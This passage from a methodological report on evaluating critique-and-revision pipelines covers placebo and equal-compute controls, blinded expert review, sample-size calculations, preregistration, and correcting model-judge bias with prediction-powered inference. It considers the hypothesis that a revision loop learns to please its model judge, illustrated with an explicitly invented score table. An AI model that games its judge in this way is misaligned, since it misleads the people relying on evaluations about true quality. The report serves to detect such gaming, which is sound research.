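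A baseline can also lose because its method for selecting among drafts is poor. In *InterveneBench* (2026), which tests models on designing social science studies, a multi-agent system raised scores by 15% to 25%, while best-of-six sampling with a similar number of tokens raised them by 6% to 9%. This result favours the multi-agent system, but the sampling method kept the answer the model rated with the highest confidence, and a model's confidence may be a poor guide to quality. Merging the drafts avoids having to select one, and it was the strongest method in the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues.

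The other versions need the same search tools as the pipeline. If the critic is a second model, that model should write one of the baseline's two drafts.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* offers a good template for a control in which the reviser gets no critique. It kept the drafts, reviser, revision prompt and settings the same in every condition, and counted every revision instead of only the successful ones. A stricter control gives the reviser a critique of some other answer. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a preregistered study of small models that repair their own code, used such placebos. Among the versions that learned from errors through training, one trained on mismatched error reports scored highest, though perhaps not by a meaningful margin.

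A placebo shouldn't be the only control, because irrelevant advice can do harm. In the *Co-Evolving* study, critiques written for a different answer led to worse results than no critique, so a comparison with the placebo alone would have overstated the critic's benefit. The placebo would work better as an optional fifth version.

### What each view predicts

Experts and model judges would then compare the full pipeline with each alternative, without knowing which answer is which.

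| View | Blinded experts | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The critic improves answers | Prefer the full pipeline to all three alternatives | Agree with the experts |
| The loop learns to please its judge | See no improvement over the single pass, or a decline | Clearly prefer the full pipeline |
| Gains come from extra computation or outside information | Prefer the full pipeline to the single pass, but not to the equal-compute baseline | Show much the same pattern |

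The real result would probably be a mixture, so the experts should also give each answer a score. Here is an invented set of average scores out of 10:

| | Single pass | Revision without a critique | Equal-compute baseline | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Model judge | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

All three views would be partly right here. The experts give the pipeline 7.1 and plain revision 6.8, so the critique adds 0.3 points. But the equal-compute baseline gains 0.5 points with the experts, compared with 0.6 for the pipeline, and the pipeline's gain with the judge is 1.5 points, two and a half times its gain with the experts. A developer with these numbers would probably choose the baseline.

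### Mistakes that experts make

Experts are the best available standard for this test, but they can reward the wrong things. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch and started others from a GPT-4o draft, which they could edit directly or by giving the model instructions. Two other doctors in the study then rated each answer without knowing how its author had produced it.

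The raters scored the answers based on drafts higher for accuracy, completeness and safety. Those answers were also almost four times as long (about 340 characters compared with 90). Some of the preference was probably deserved, because doctors who wrote from scratch worried about leaving something out. But in group discussions, the same doctors said that patients need short, direct answers, and they usually shortened the drafts they edited. Their ratings therefore didn't quite match their stated preferences.

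The doctors also left errors in the drafts. They made no changes to 76% of the drafts when editing directly and 65% when giving instructions. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. A doctor would have said two weeks but left the advice unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". The doctors also disagreed about what makes a good answer. Some wanted advice tailored to each patient, while others wanted the same advice across the hospital.

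One way to control for length is to give all four versions the same word limit. This may remove useful content along with padding, so a second set of comparisons should use answers of natural length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that length should not always be treated as a bias. Correcting a model judge for length reduced the share of the best summaries it found from 52% to 43% on a set where people gave longer summaries higher scores. If experts prefer the pipeline's answers only at their natural length, the experts' separate scores can help show whether the additional text was useful.

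Those separate scores should cover at least correctness, usefulness and style. Experts should list any factual errors before they say which answer they prefer, because fluent writing can otherwise make an answer seem more accurate than it is.

Reviewers need time and sources to check facts, but sources can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the cited passages supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one passage supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23.

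The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the most tempting wrong answers may have come with the most plausible passages. Still, the risk is relevant to a pipeline like Microsoft's, whose critic is told to make sure that claims have citations. The pipeline's answers may look better supported to an expert even when the cited passage is on the right subject but does not support the claim.

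Experts should write down the main points of a good answer before reading any version. For each pair, they should all have the same independent sources, as well as those the answers cite. The researchers can plant known errors in a few extra answers to estimate how many errors the experts miss.

When two experts disagree about a fact, a third can settle it by checking the sources. But experts who disagree about which answer is more useful may both be right about what they would want, so the study should report those disagreements without resolving them. It should also report how often experts agreed before any discussion.

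*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the value of giving reviewers the original records. The system plans, writes and edits reports on rare-disease cases. On published cases from five groups of diseases, model judges scored its strongest version at an average of 83 out of 100 and the human reports at 76. In a separate study of 30 hospital cases, three clinical experts checked each set of reports against the patient's records. They gave the system's reports an average of 7.4 or 7.6 out of 10, depending on the input, and the clinicians' reports 7.5. The two results are not directly comparable because the cases differed, but the experts' scores did not show the clear lead found by the model judges.

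### Checking whether the experts were really blind

Even without labels, an expert may be able to guess which answer came from the pipeline, and beliefs about authorship affect preferences. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and models chose between passages by GPT-4 and by the French writer Raymond Queneau. Both groups of judges chose the GPT-4 passage more often when it was falsely labeled as written by a human. The effect was about two and a half times as large for models as for people, so model judges need blinding too.

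Chu and colleagues showed five pairs of case reports to each of 32 clinicians, all with at least five years' experience of reviewing such reports. Each pair contained a published report and one by MedCaseAgent on the same case. The clinicians guessed which report a model had written and said which they preferred. They preferred MedCaseAgent's more often.

The paper's headline figure is that 26 of the 32 clinicians, or 81.3%, identified the generated report in no more than three of their five pairs. That sounds like strong evidence that they couldn't tell, but three out of five is already better than chance. Someone who guesses at random gets three or fewer right with probability

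$$1 - \frac{5 + 1}{2^5} = \frac{26}{32} = 81.25\%.$$

On this measure, the clinicians therefore did exactly as well as random guessers would. This is good evidence that they weren't strongly able to spot the generated reports, since clinicians who were right 70% of the time would produce a count of about 15. But clinicians who were right 55% of the time would produce about 24, which is hard to distinguish from 26. The share of all 160 guesses that were right would be more informative. Four model judges who took a similar test identified the report from MedCaseAgent's strongest version in 64% of pairs, so there were at least some clues.

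In other studies, people were also close to chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written texts and 64% of human ones. But *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that people who reported more knowledge of a subject judged news articles about it more accurately. Results from the general public may therefore understate what experts can detect.

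In a test of critique and revision, a model has written all the answers, so the researchers should ask experts which one came from the full pipeline, after the experts have given their preference. A high share of correct guesses would not by itself show that bias caused the preference, because an expert who expects revision to help will reasonably guess that the better answer is the revised one. The researchers should therefore also ask for the reason behind each guess. A guess based on content, such as "it corrected the dosage", is much less worrying than one based on format, such as "it has the usual headings".

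### How many comparisons the study needs

Suppose that experts choose one answer from each pair and that a share $p$ of them prefer the full pipeline. To detect a difference from an even split with 80% power, at the two-sided 5% level, the study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent pairs. Here 80% power means that if the preference is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding it.

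| True preference for the pipeline | Expert gain | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 194 |
| 55% | 10 points | about 780 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of pairs required. The larger number may be closer to what the study needs, because the pipeline's advantage is probably smaller over a good equal-compute baseline than over a single pass.

Verdicts from the same expert are not fully independent. If each expert judges five pairs and the correlation between verdicts from the same expert is 0.1, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.4$, from 194 to about 270, which takes about 55 experts. With ten pairs each, the study would need about 370 pairs but only 37 experts, which may be easier if recruitment is the main difficulty. Reusing a question for several pairs creates the same problem, so each comparison should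 use as many different questions as possible.

Each reviewer can also judge only a limited number of answers accurately. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy fell after about 30 judgments in a row. Their participants made only about two judgments each on average, so this finding must come from a few very active people. Long technical answers would probably tire a reviewer much sooner than news articles would.

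Comparing the pipeline with all three alternatives takes about 815 judgments, or roughly 163 experts making five each. Even that may be too few to show that the pipeline beats every alternative, as the critic's defenders need it to. If each comparison has 80% power and the three are independent, the chance of detecting all three advantages is $0.8^3$, or 51%.

The other two views predict that some differences are close to zero, which is harder to establish. An even split in a study with 194 pairs is compatible with a true preference of up to about 57% in either direction. The researchers could decide in advance that a preference between 45% and 55% is too small to matter. If experts are in fact evenly split, the study would need about 860 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of showing, with the standard equivalence test, that the true figure lies in that range.

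### What to decide before seeing the results

Many seemingly minor choices in such a study can change its conclusion, including how the researchers count ties. Suppose that in 100 pairs, experts prefer the pipeline 45 times and the alternative 35 times, and call 20 pairs a tie. The pipeline's share is 56% if the researchers exclude ties, 55% if they split them equally, and 45% if they count only outright wins. Excluding ties also shrinks the sample, so researchers who expect 20% ties need about 243 pairs to end up with 194.

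The instructions can also affect the number of ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that procedures meant to remove a judge's biases may turn moderate differences in quality into ties, and so hide real improvements.

The researchers should also name the exact pipeline they will test. If they try five versions that make no difference and test each at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to work, assuming the tests are independent. They can develop the versions on other questions and show the experts only the best one's responses. They should develop and select the equal-compute baseline in the same way, or the comparison will favour whichever method received more tuning.

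A stopping rule prevents a similar error. If the researchers check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, a pipeline with no effect will produce a significant result about 14% of the time. They can set the number of pairs in advance or use a stricter threshold at each check.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) is an example of this preparation. The benchmark tests how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, and Gumus plans to have physicians grade 52 of the agents' answers without knowing which agent wrote each one. Before any physician saw the answers, he froze them and recorded a digital fingerprint of each one to reveal any later changes. By then he had also settled the statistical analysis and a rule for choosing the main judge from two models.

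The last rule matters because the judges can disagree sharply. One penalised irrelevant sources in 43% of a set of answers and the other in 1%, which changed how some agents ranked. If Gumus had left choosing the judge until later, he could have picked the one that gave the more interesting result. As of late November 2026, the physicians had not started grading.

### Using a few expert labels to correct many model judgments

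Experts may be able to judge only a few hundred pairs, while a model can judge thousands. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study ways to combine the two. The simplest is called prediction-powered inference. It takes the model judge's result on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error, measured on a smaller set that experts have also judged:

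$$\text{corrected preference} = \bar{J}_{\text{large}} - (\bar{J}_{\text{small}} - \bar{E}_{\text{small}}).$$

Here $\bar{J}$ and $\bar{E}$ are the shares of pairs in which the judge and the experts prefer the full pipeline. For example:

| Pairs | Judge prefers the pipeline | Experts prefer the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, seen only by the judge | 70% | – |
| 200 others, seen by both | 69% | 57% |

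On the smaller set, the judge's preference figure is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from 70% gives 58%, which reduces the gain from 40 points to 16.

The correction removes the judge's bias, but 2,000 model judgments still add much less precision than 2,000 expert judgments would. Suppose the judge and the experts disagree on 44 of the 200 shared pairs. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, the corrected figure then has a standard error of 3.4 points, barely better than the 3.5 points from the expert labels alone. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the experts' poorly, and reduces the error to 3.0 points, about as precise as 280 expert judgments. The judge's uncorrected result has a much narrower 95% interval, 68% to 72%, but that interval is centered on a biased estimate.

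*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests a version of this correction on a public benchmark and in a live product test. The correction relies on the expert-labelled pairs being a random sample of all the pairs. Ling and colleagues kept the questions with the clearest favourite for their blind test, and a sample chosen that way would leave out many of the close pairs, where a judge is most likely to err.

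The correction can fail badly if researchers measure a judge's errors on one system and apply the result to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. An older correction method, which assumed that the judge made the same kinds of error on both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With separate labels for each model, the same method did not establish which one was ahead. The refined version of prediction-powered inference, which also used separate labels, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

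*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that a correction can remain valid when the labelled answers differ from the ones under test. Fiedler explains that this holds if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on which system wrote it. A critique loop is likely to break that condition, because revision changes the features that sway a judge. The study therefore needs separate expert labels for each of its three comparisons, and new ones whenever the developer changes the pipeline. Adding a new judge takes less work, since it can score the pairs that experts have already labelled.
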